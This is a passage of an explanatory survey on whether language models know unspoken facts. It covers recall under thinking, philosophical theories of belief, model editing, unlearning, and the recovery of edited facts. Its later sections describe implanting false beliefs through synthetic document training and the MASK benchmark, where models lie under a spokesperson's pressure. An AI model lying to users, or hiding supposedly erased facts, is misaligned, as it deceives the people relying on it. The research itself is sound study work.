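In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For unencoded facts, Calderon and colleagues give the share recovered as 5% to 15% in one place and 5% to 20% in another, and their detailed results imply 4% to 19%. Thinking also helped more where direct recall was weaker. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones.

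The researchers considered three explanations for the gains from thinking. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that some are right by luck. It might also let the model derive the answer from other facts, or help it retrieve a stored answer. They rejected the first explanation for models trained to think, because these became more consistently right over eight attempts. The Gemma models, which thought only because they were prompted to, became less consistent, so more varied answers may explain their gains.

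They favour retrieval over derivation as the explanation because thinking helped mainly with encoded facts and the questions needed no chain of reasoning. They acknowledge that the first reason is not decisive, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to derive it. The numbers are also small for the best models. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts, and thinking recovered about six of them.

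Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps recall, mainly in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Repeating the sentence helped more than including it once, so the model seems to use the extra tokens for further computation regardless of their content, an effect the researchers call a computational buffer. The filler contains no premises to reason from, so these gains are hard to explain as derivation.

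With its real thoughts, the model appears to have scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler would account for more than three-quarters of the gain on a single attempt. On a measure that gives repeated attempts more weight, filler never matched real thinking, and performance eventually fell when the filler became very long.

The second mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. The researchers took the facts from the model's thoughts, removed any that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. This worked better than filler of similar length. For instance, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without help, but it gave the right one after seeing a list of the earlier kings.

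That example doesn't separate retrieval from derivation very well. Once the model has listed nine kings, it only has to recall who came next, which is a different question from the original. For a reversed question, the model can similarly list bands from Manchester and check where each played first. In both cases it still retrieves a stored fact, but it reaches the answer through other facts. Comparing types of question gives better evidence for retrieval. If thinking worked mainly by derivation, it should help most with questions that need several steps. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign of this, although they had few such questions.

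Priming can also mislead a model. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact in the thoughts was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. A difference remained, but the evidence for it was a regression slope below 1, which random variation can also produce.

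Developers can also train a model to recall better. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on other trivia questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on real Google queries. The reward training didn't include these questions, so most of the facts behind the new correct answers were probably in the model already. On SimpleQA, a harder test, the score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The trained model's reasoning didn't look consistently better. Often it just stated the right answer sooner, which suggests that training made facts easier to retrieve more than it helped the model derive them.

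## Do theories of knowledge and belief count the unspoken fact?

Most of the tests described so far depend on the assumption that a language model can know facts. If it can't, a model could store the capital of France and recall it after every prompt without knowing it. Even if models can know facts, that leaves open what a knower must be able to do with a fact it isn't stating.

### Can a model know anything?

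*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that a bare language model can't know a fact. A model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". People see a fact in the first case and a nursery rhyme in the second, but the model is predicting likely words in both. Shanahan concludes that knowing where Burundi is differs from knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". A system with beliefs would need to be able to correct them against evidence from the world, and a bare model has only text. Shanahan accepts that a model stores or encodes knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

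On this view, the ranking in the running example doesn't matter, because a bare model wouldn't know the capital of France even if it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.99.

One of Shanahan's examples involves a generic continuation. Boris Frump is an invented politician whom some people revere and others revile, and a bare model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with either praise or an insult. If developers then train the model on ratings from people who prefer neutral replies, it might write "a well-known politician" instead. Shanahan argues that the trained model still predicts text, but now it predicts text that the raters would approve of. The example also suggests that training could make the model rank a generic phrase first without removing anything it has stored about the person.

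*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) also argues that, because models are trained to predict tokens, any beliefs they had would be about which tokens go together. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object that Shanahan's version of this argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and in the process humans came to track the truth about many things. A model might similarly track what is true because this helps it predict text.

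Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree, but they don't conclude that models have beliefs. The representation should be accurate on questions the model ought to get right, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. None of these standards requires the model to name Paris after one particular prompt. The probes that failed on negated sentences in Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work fell short on coherence.

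In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise an objection that this reply does not answer. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the dictionary and the snow only carry information and know nothing. Knowing requires believing, and a belief is a state that is supposed to be true. A man who falsely believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, but he could imagine the same thing without making one.

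The internal states of a base model are supposed to predict its training text. Suppose most authors in the training collection wrongly wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A base model that predicted "Sydney" would be working properly, so by this argument the state behind its prediction isn't a belief, even if it represents Australia. Hofweber and colleagues think further training can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, connect the model to a camera, or choose the training text for its truth, the model's internal states are then supposed to be true and might count as beliefs.

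This view makes belief depend on how a model was trained as well as on what it stores. Two models could store the capital of France in the same way, and only the one trained for truthfulness would believe that it is Paris. Oddly, the view also implies that the base version of Gemma 3 would lack beliefs and the other version Khalil and Mourad tested would have them, even though the base version had better recall.

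For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues define the strength of a belief in a way that ignores generic replies. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and compute

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here *as*(*p*) is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and *ds*(*p*) is the total for those that dissent. Suppose a model is asked whether Paris is the capital of France, and it gives assent a probability of 0.30 and dissent 0.02. The remaining 0.68 goes to replies that avoid the question. The formula leaves these out, so the strength of the belief is 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94.

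A high value doesn't guarantee that the model can tell Paris from Lyon. A model that tends to say "yes" might assign 0.27 to assent and 0.03 to dissent when asked about Lyon, which makes the strength of that belief 0.90. Hofweber and colleagues accept such results, treating consistency as something a rational believer ought to achieve rather than a condition for having beliefs.

### Lower standards for belief

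Other philosophers require less. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the modest position that models can have mental states that differ from human ones, as animals' beliefs presumably do. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests avoiding the dispute by speaking of generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Researchers can then ask whether a model represents Paris as the capital of France without first settling whether it has a mind.

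A further option is to treat belief as whatever best predicts behaviour. On this view, a system has a belief if assuming that it does, and that it acts rationally, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, rounds of the deduction game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

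$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where *P* is the probability that the model says yes, and *a* and *b* are constants for each prompt. The number *z* plays the part of the belief. For the most capable models, predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The formula allows a strong belief to have little effect on a particular output. Smolin and Wilder didn't test unfinished sentences, but suppose the formula held for "The capital of France is", with *a* at −6.1 and *b* at 1. A belief of 0.95 that the capital is Paris would then give "Paris" a probability of 0.04 as the next word, as in the running example. That is about 18 times the probability with a belief of 0.5, which would be 0.002. But the study's evidence concerns judgements about cases described in the prompt, so it doesn't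 show that recall of stored facts follows the same pattern.

### Five definitions of knowledge

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. In the table, *p* is a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France".

| Definition | A model knows *p* if | Condition on belief |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true and the model believes it | High confidence in *p* and in everything that follows from it, and no belief that rules *p* out |
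| Justified true belief | *p* is true, and the model believes it with a justification | High confidence in *p* |
| Basic knowledge | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | None |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes it purely out of truthfulness | High confidence in *p* |
| Useful prediction | The model probably meets the true-belief standard for *p* and for relevant facts that follow | As for true belief, but only probably, and only for relevant facts |

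Four of the five definitions require confidence above some threshold. Fierro and colleagues specify that this confidence is relative to the other values *p* could take, because a model can give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. "A city of contrasts" isn't another value for the capital of France, so it doesn't count against "Paris". If "Lyon" and "London" are the only alternatives, confidence in "Paris" is 0.93.

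They don't specify how high the threshold should be, and the result depends on how many alternatives there are. If 50 more cities had a probability of 0.0005 each, confidence in "Paris" would drop to 0.59, but a same-type margin wouldn't change, because "Paris" would still be 20 times as probable as its nearest rival.

The true-belief definition, based on the work of Crispin Sartwell, adds a demand for coherence. Writing *B* for belief, the full condition is

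$$B^+(p) \iff B(p) \;\wedge\; \forall q\,[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow B(q)] \;\wedge\; \neg\exists q\,[B(q) \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)]$$

The model that says "yes" to both Paris and Lyon fails the last part, because a country whose only capital is Lyon doesn't have Paris as its capital. Taken literally, the middle part is too strict for anyone to meet, since infinitely many statements follow from any fact.

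Fierro and colleagues illustrate the condition with three answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: platypuses are mammals, platypuses lay eggs, and mammals don't lay eggs. These can't all be true if the last one has no exceptions, so by the true-belief definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. But people who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean mammals in general, and they can say so while knowing about the platypus. The example may therefore reflect the strictness of the test more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

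The definition based on useful prediction, from J. L. Austin, is less strict. It requires the fact to be usable, meaning that believing it leads to other correct and relevant beliefs most of the time. By this standard, Llama 3 knows that platypuses are mammals. A tester could apply it to the running example by asking where a traveller to the French capital should book a hotel. The next-token probabilities after "The capital of France is" don't show how the model would answer that question.

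Justification is hard to assess for a fact like this one. Fierro and colleagues suggest asking the model to explain its answer, or tracing the answer to a training text that states it. There is little to explain about which city is the capital, so tracing seems the better test. Either way, how the model continues one unfinished sentence doesn't settle whether it has a justification.

Intellectual virtue is the hardest condition for a model to meet. A base model writes "Paris" because the word is likely, not because it's true, and developers usually train chatbots to be helpful and polite as well as truthful. If truthfulness has to be the only motive, probably no current model qualifies. Fierro and colleagues suggest a weaker test, which is whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it. Saynova and colleagues tried to do something close to this.

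Only the definition of basic knowledge can require a model to assert a fact in order to know it, and only on an extreme reading, in which the knowledge bank is whatever the model outputs. On that reading, the model in the example wouldn't know the capital, because with greedy decoding it writes "a". But a model that wrote "Lyon" would count as knowing that the capital is Lyon, because this definition has no separate condition that *p* be true. The definition also poorly represents the view it's based on, that of Timothy Williamson. He holds that knowledge can't be broken down into belief and other parts, but still thinks that whoever knows something believes it. Fierro and colleagues themselves recommend other definitions.

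Their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, found little support for basic knowledge. Among philosophers, 84% disagreed with it and 62% agreed with intellectual virtue, the definition that would be hardest for models to satisfy. That may help explain why only 11% of the philosophers said language models know things now, compared with 34% of the computer scientists.

### Knowing without being sure

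All these definitions except basic knowledge make belief part of knowledge. Colin Radford challenged this in 1966 with a story about a student named Jean, who is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth died, he feels he is guessing. Many of his answers are right, and he concludes that he knew some history after all. Radford thought that Jean knew Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it.

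David Armstrong replied in 1969 that Jean's case isn't clear enough to test a theory. He thought philosophers should first build a theory of knowledge and belief on firmer evidence, then see what it implies about Jean. Rose and Schaffer (2012) report in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* that he also suggested a student like Jean might hold two conflicting beliefs. People might notice his belief that Elizabeth I did not die in 1603 and overlook his belief that she did.

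Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, surveyed students at the University of Wisconsin on this question. In their version of the story, Kate has memorised the date, panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes "1603" as a guess. They added four other stories and asked 30 people whether each character knew the fact and another 30 whether each character believed it.

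| Story | Knows | Believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate guesses the date she had memorised | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| A professor has seen proof that athletes are good students but treats them as slow | 63% | 23% |
| A woman finds a film's monsters unrealistic but panics when a friend turns on a tap | 83% | 30% |
| A husband sees the signs of his wife's affair but insists that she is faithful | 87% | 67% |

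Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to think and act as if it's true. Kate has the capacity to produce the date, but in her panic she lacks the tendency to rely on it. Schwitzgebel describes people with such mixed tendencies as in between believing and not believing. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether Kate believes that the queen died in 1603, even though she clearly knows it.

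Rose and Schaffer reply that Kate does believe it. They distinguish an occurrent belief, which is a thought someone consciously endorses, from a dispositional belief, which is information available to the mind. Most of what people know is dispositional. For example, people know that 7 + 5 = 12 even when they aren't thinking about it. Kate's panic masks her disposition, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it.

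They first repeated the survey with both questions put to the same people, and 18 of 35 still said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it. When they worded the question to bring out the dispositional sense, people tended to say that she believed it too. Confusion between the two senses could account for much of the original gap. If everyone thought that Kate had the dispositional belief but not the occurrent one, and half the participants had each sense in mind, then with 87% saying she knew, about 43% would say she believed, close to the actual 37%. But *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't assume that knowledge requires belief.

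Chalmers applies the same distinction to neural networks, where dispositional attitudes would lie in the weights and occurrent ones in the activity that a prompt produces. His example of a dispositional attitude is a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. On this account an unspoken fact is not unusual, because most beliefs are inactive most of the time. A probe of the hidden states after one prompt tests for an occurrent attitude, so the model may still have the dispositional one even if the probe detects nothing.

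### How well do the human cases fit?

Kate gives the right answer without confidence, whereas the model in the running example ranks "Paris" well above other cities but doesn't give the answer. Her story is therefore relevant to whether knowledge requires confidence, not whether it requires giving the answer. A model that replies "unsure" and then names the right city when forced to guess would be more like her.

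Ben's case is closer to the model's, because he has information that isn't guiding what he does. But driving towards a closed bridge conflicts with believing that it's closed, just as answering "Lyon" conflicts with believing that the capital is Paris. Writing "a city of contrasts" doesn't conflict with that belief about Paris, so it isn't a sign of mixed tendencies. The idea of in-between belief is a much better fit for a model that sometimes answers "Paris" and sometimes "Lyon".

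The running example doesn't need a mask either. An unfinished sentence in a travel guide isn't a request for the name of the capital, so nothing has triggered the disposition to give it. Masking matters when a model fails a direct question, but the claim that its knowledge is masked then needs independent support, because otherwise it could excuse any wrong answer. Rose and Schaffer offer such support for Kate. She had studied the date, her guess was right for a reason, and she would probably remember it later that day. The equivalent for a model would be success in other contexts, which tests of encoding check for.

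"Capacity" needs a similar restriction, because a model that samples can eventually produce almost any string. In the running example, it writes "Lyon" twice in every 1,000 draws. If occasionally producing a word were enough, every model would have the capacity to state every fact that fits into a few tokens. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel assume that Kate wrote "1603" because of a trace her studying had left. Likewise, a model's "Paris" should depend on the prompt being about France.

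The tip-of-the-tongue state is another case of knowledge that a person briefly cannot retrieve. In 1966 the psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill read out definitions of rare words, such as "sextant", and studied people who felt they were about to remember the word. These people could often give the word's first letter or number of syllables, and they could reject wrong words that came to mind. Most people would say they knew the word all along.

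A person in this state is trying to produce the word and is aware of failing. Nothing in the running example corresponds to that. The comparison suits a model that gets a direct question wrong but shows partial knowledge, for instance by giving the right first letter. Even then it is imperfect, because a model will often state a wrong answer fluently where a person would say that they can't recall the word.

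The most natural comparison is still with the woman who says "a city" when someone asks about the capital of France. If she could say "Paris" when pressed, her vague reply doesn't show that she lacks the fact. We rarely need to check this with people, because those who know a capital can nearly always name it when asked. But models often fail on one wording and succeed on another, so the comparison holds only for a model that would also say "Paris" when pressed.

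### What the model can do with the fact

In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose describing such cases with an access table, which records the information available to a person for each purpose, rather than saying that the person either has a piece of information or lacks it. One of their examples is people who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but can say at once that "dreamt" is one if someone suggests it. A single list of what these people know can't explain both responses, because "dreamt" would have to be on the list for one and missing for the other.

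| Purpose | Is the information about "dreamt" available? |
|---|---|
| Naming an English word that ends in "mt" | No |
| Saying whether "dreamt" is an English word that ends in "mt" | Yes |

The table below does the same for three invented models. All of them rank "a" first after "The capital of France is".

| Task | Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free continuation | "The capital of France is" | "a city of contrasts" | "a city of contrasts" | "a city of contrasts" |
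| Direct question | "What is the capital of France?" | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "Lyon" |
| Multiple choice | "Is the capital of France Paris, Lyon or London?" | "Paris" | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
| Further inference | "Which river runs through the capital of France?" | "The Seine" | "The Rhône" | "The Rhône" |

The first row is the same for all three models, so we can't tell from it which of them has the fact. Model A can use the fact for every other purpose. Model B can pick it out but can't produce it or reason from it, like the people who recognise "dreamt". Model C shows no access to it and seems to have a false belief instead, since the Rhône runs through Lyon.

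The last row is the easiest to misread. A model could answer "the Seine" without first identifying the city, because the word often appears near "France" and "capital". A better test would be to change the stored fact and see whether the answer changes. Chalmers describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers altered GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised visitors to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". An access table would therefore need separate rows for giving travel advice and completing the reversed sentence.

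An access table with a separate row for every possible prompt would only list the model's behaviour and couldn't predict anything new. Smolin and Wilder's experiment offers a way to check whether separate rows are needed. If one number predicts a model's answers across many prompts, a single belief can replace many rows. One number didn't predict the answers of their weaker models this way, so those models need the separate rows.

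### Where the theories agree and part

The theories disagree about whether models can know things, but only the extreme reading of basic knowledge treats the rank of the generic continuation "a" as a reason to deny that the model knows the capital. Shanahan would deny that the bare model knows it whatever the ranking was. On the other accounts, knowledge depends on things the ranking doesn't measure, such as the model's confidence in the capital compared with other cities, consistency with its other answers, or what it does when someone asks.

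The theories disagree about Model A if it is a base model. Hofweber and colleagues would say that it carries the information without believing it, because nobody trained it to be truthful. On the predictive view, its training doesn't matter as long as attributing the belief to it predicts its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein would want to find an internal representation of truth that the model uses, and the table can't show whether it has one. If developers had trained Model A for truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues could accept that it believes the fact, and the remaining disputes would be about justification and motive.

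The accounts divide differently over Model B. Someone who equates knowing with a capacity could credit it with a limited one, since it picks "Paris" from a list. On Schwitzgebel's account, it would probably fall between believing and not believing. It fails the true-belief definition because its direct answer contradicts its choice from the list. It also fails the useful-prediction account because it can't get from the capital to the right river. Under Elga and Rayo's approach, we would record what it can and can't do without having to decide whether it "really" knows.

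## How should evaluators decide what a model believes?

An access table is enough for many purposes, but some practical claims require deciding what the model believes. Calling a false answer a lie presupposes that the model believes something else. Developers who say they have given a model a new belief, or erased a dangerous fact from it, also need a test of what it believes. If that test is too easy to pass, private or dangerous information could remain in the model after its developers think they have removed it.

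### Edited facts

Model editing changes what a trained model says about a subject by changing a few of its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME and tested it with CounterFact, which they built for the purpose. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true answer with a false one, such as "medicine" as the field of the physicist Pierre Curie. The Efficacy Score is the share of *N* edits after which the new, false answer is more probable than the old one:

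$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[P(\text{new}_i) > P(\text{old}_i)]$$

This measure takes the same-type margin against a single rival and keeps only its sign, which shows which of the two answers the model ranks higher. Suppose three developers each try to make the model in the running example say that the capital of France is Lyon. The results are invented.

| Next token | Before editing | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
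|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Paris | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Lyon | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.60 |
| Passes the pairwise test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greedy decoding prints | a | a | a | Lyon |

All three edits pass, but only edit C makes the model print "Lyon". After edit A, "Lyon" would come up about once in 83 draws. Edit B passes by making "Paris" less probable, without making "Lyon" any more probable. The score would also miss a third city that outranked both.

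Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average lead of the new answer. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL before editing and after each of three editing methods.

| Method | New answer ahead | Average lead | Ahead in paraphrases | Average lead in paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | −4.8 points | 24.7% | −5.0 points |
| KE | 84.3% | 33.9 points | 75.4% | 14.6 points |
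| MEND | 99.1% | 70.9 points | 65.4% | 12.2 points |
| ROME | 100.0% | 97.9 points | 96.4% | 62.7 points |

ROME's edits give the new answer a lead of 97.9 points, so they resemble edit C, at least in the wording used for the edit. The pairwise score is more misleading for weaker methods. KE puts the new answer ahead in three-quarters of the paraphrases, but its average lead there is only 14.6 points. An editing method that did nothing would score 22%, because the false answer was ahead that often without an edit.

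Another of their tests, which works like a subject swap, checks whether the model still ranks the old answer above the new one for similar subjects, such as other physicists. Before editing, the model did this in 78% of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved a perfect Efficacy Score but reduced this figure to 40%, so the model had partly learned to give the new answer whoever the prompt was about.

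Researchers still use the pairwise score. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), for instance, uses it and also tests whether an edit carries over to questions that need two facts. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest building should also say that the tallest building is in France.

### Erased facts

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget part of its training data, for example because a person has asked a company to remove information about them. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested such methods on 200 invented authors. They trained two small models on 20 questions and answers about each author, then tried to make the models forget some of the authors. Their truth ratio compares wrong answers with a paraphrase of the right one:

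$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here *q* is the question, *ã* is the paraphrased right answer and *W* is a set of five wrong answers. The exponents correct for length. The paraphrase matters because training inflates the probability of the exact wording the model saw.

One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. Suppose the right answer, historical fiction, scores 0.40 and the wrong genres average 0.20, so *R* is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. Developers then train the model to reply "I do not know the answer", and every genre's score falls to a hundredth of what it was. *R* is now 0.002/0.004, which is still 0.5. The model never names the genre, but the ratio shows that it still favours the right one. Maini and colleagues use the term "illusion of forgetting" for a similar case, in which greedy answers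 become wrong while the right answer keeps its probability.

A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the model remembers the answer, since a name or a phrase can hint at it. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the ratios with those of a model that was never trained on those authors. Their "forget quality" is the *p*-value of a test for a difference between the two sets of ratios, so a high value means that the test found no clear difference.

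A high *p*-value can also result from too few questions, and the smallest test had only 40. Even so, none of the four unlearning methods reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on that test. Some did on larger tests, but those models had become unusable.

The choice of reference answer also affects the result. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality depends heavily on whether researchers score the original answer or a paraphrase.

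*TULIP* (2026) still uses forget quality, along with four-option questions about biological, chemical and computer security hazards. It treats accuracy near 25% on these questions, the level of random guessing, as a sign of successful unlearning. But a model that always chose option A would also score about 25%, whatever it had stored, much like the model that always replied "YES" in the study by Villuri and colleagues.

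### Bringing back the original answer

Even a convincing edit may leave the old fact in place. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with five methods. They then kept the edited weights fixed and trained a prefix, a sequence of 16 artificial input vectors placed before the prompt, to bring back the original answers for 1,000 edited facts.

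The researchers then put the same prefix before prompts about 1,000 other edited facts. On average, the models' top prediction matched the one from before the edit in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for a prefix made of ordinary text tokens. This is better evidence than the experiment in which Ruscio and Thompson raised the right answer directly, because the prefix wasn't trained on the answers to these facts, so they had to come from the models' weights or from guessing.

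However, "recovery" here means returning to the earlier prediction, whether or not it was right. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL completed only 21.7% of the prompts correctly, so most of its restored predictions were probably wrong or generic. The measure would count a return to a generic word such as "a" as a recovered fact. The 80% therefore shows how well the prefix undoes an edit, not how many facts survived the edit.

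Baser and colleagues also tried the prefixes on unedited models. The table gives averages over the three models and five prefixes for each.

| Condition | Reply gives the right answer | Reply begins with the standard form of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 35.8% | 21.1% |
| With prefix | 55.1% | 50.9% |

The prefix cut the share of right replies that began with something else, such as a preamble or another name for the answer, from about two-fifths to less than a tenth. So it worked partly by making the models state the answer at once, which would move "Paris" above "a". The share of replies that were right in any form also rose by 19 points, so the prefix drew out answers that the models otherwise didn't give within the 32-token limit.

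Some of these answers may be guesses. CounterFact's 21,919 records have only 749 different answers, so training a prefix on 1,000 records could teach it to favour the common answers. Testing the prefix on invented people would show how often it does this.

### Implanted beliefs

An edited model might repeat a new fact without relying on it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 24 false claims, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Some were plausible events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival league. Others were technical errors or absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

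They implanted each claim in three ways: a persuasive system prompt (the best of 20), AlphaEdit (a more recent relative of ROME), and synthetic document fine-tuning. For the last, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

The researchers then measured how much the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept the claim when challenged, and whether its internal states represented the claim as true. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

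Prompted models used the false claims in such tasks but often dropped them when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly on nearly every test, although Baser and colleagues measured efficacies of 92% to 97% for it. The difference is partly due to the material, since Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories, which they had to break into single sentences for AlphaEdit. Still, a high score on isolated facts evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use a more complex fact.

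Models trained on documents usually passed. Most kept the claim when told that their training had included something false and to reason from first principles. Most also kept it through four turns of debate with another model. Letting a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model think longer made little difference. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice but still recommended 450°F.

A model could produce such answers by pretending, so the researchers also told an ordinary model to pretend that each claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The document-trained models generally withstood that scrutiny, which is good evidence that they were doing more than pretending.

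Another comparison shows why direct questions aren't enough. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked about as well on direct questions as training on 40,000 varied documents, but the varied documents led to much better results on the indirect tasks.

The absurd claims took hold less well. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so whether the model believed the law depends on the task. The original model's probabilities partly predicted these failures. The probability it assigned to the false answer relative to the true one accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

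The internal evidence was mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the claims as true after either prompting or document training, so they couldn't show which claims the model would stop asserting when challenged. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in an 8-billion-parameter model and trained probes to separate them. These probes caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can distinguish from true ones, because the probe may be detecting a quirk of the training documents.

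*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents to accept any facts stated in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models gave up these beliefs more easily under push-back than beliefs they had learned from training on the facts themselves.

In the tests that used related tasks and direct questions, the judge skipped replies that took neither side. A model that answered mostly in generalities could therefore get a high belief score from a few specific replies. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting how many replies they left out.

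### When is a false answer a lie?

A model that says Lyon is the capital of France may be lying or mistaken, depending on what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to establish the model's belief before judging whether it lied. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made to get someone to accept it as true.

The MASK benchmark has 1,500 cases. In each, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, such as instructions to act as a company's spokesperson. Evaluators also ask the model about the same fact three times with neutral prompts. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. Another model converts each reply into a definite answer, or into "no clear resolution" if the reply is non-committal. When the neutral replies conflict or show no knowledge, the benchmark records "no belief",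 so nothing the model says under pressure can count as a lie.

Suppose the fact at issue is whether Paris is the capital of France.

| Replies to neutral questions | Reply under pressure | Likely record |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" each time | "No, it's Lyon" | Lie |
| "Yes" each time | "France has many great cities" | Evasion |
| "Yes", "No", "Yes" | "No, it's Lyon" | No belief |
| "Paris is a city of contrasts" each time | "No, it's Lyon" | No belief |

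In the last row, the model might still give "Yes" 20 times the probability of "No". MASK would miss this because it uses only what the model writes. A model that ranks the truth above the alternatives but answers in generalities therefore counts as having no belief, so its answers can't count as lies. This avoids wrongly classifying confused models as lying, but it also means that developers could lower a model's lie rate by making it vague.

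The reported lie rates depend on this rule. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lied in only 13.1% but was honest in only 13.9%. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question or had no recorded belief. Larger models tended to lie more, and the trend weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers left out cases without a belief.

Consistency can also make a guess look like a belief. A model that answers "London" whenever it is asked where an English person was born would give the same answer three times. If it then answered "Leeds" under pressure, MASK would count this as a lie, even though the model had never learned the birthplace.

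The labels have some independent support. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked about its earlier statement, its admissions and denials agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases labelled as lies or honest answers. In those cases, the model could usually give a different answer once the pressure was gone.

### Belief and compliance under pressure

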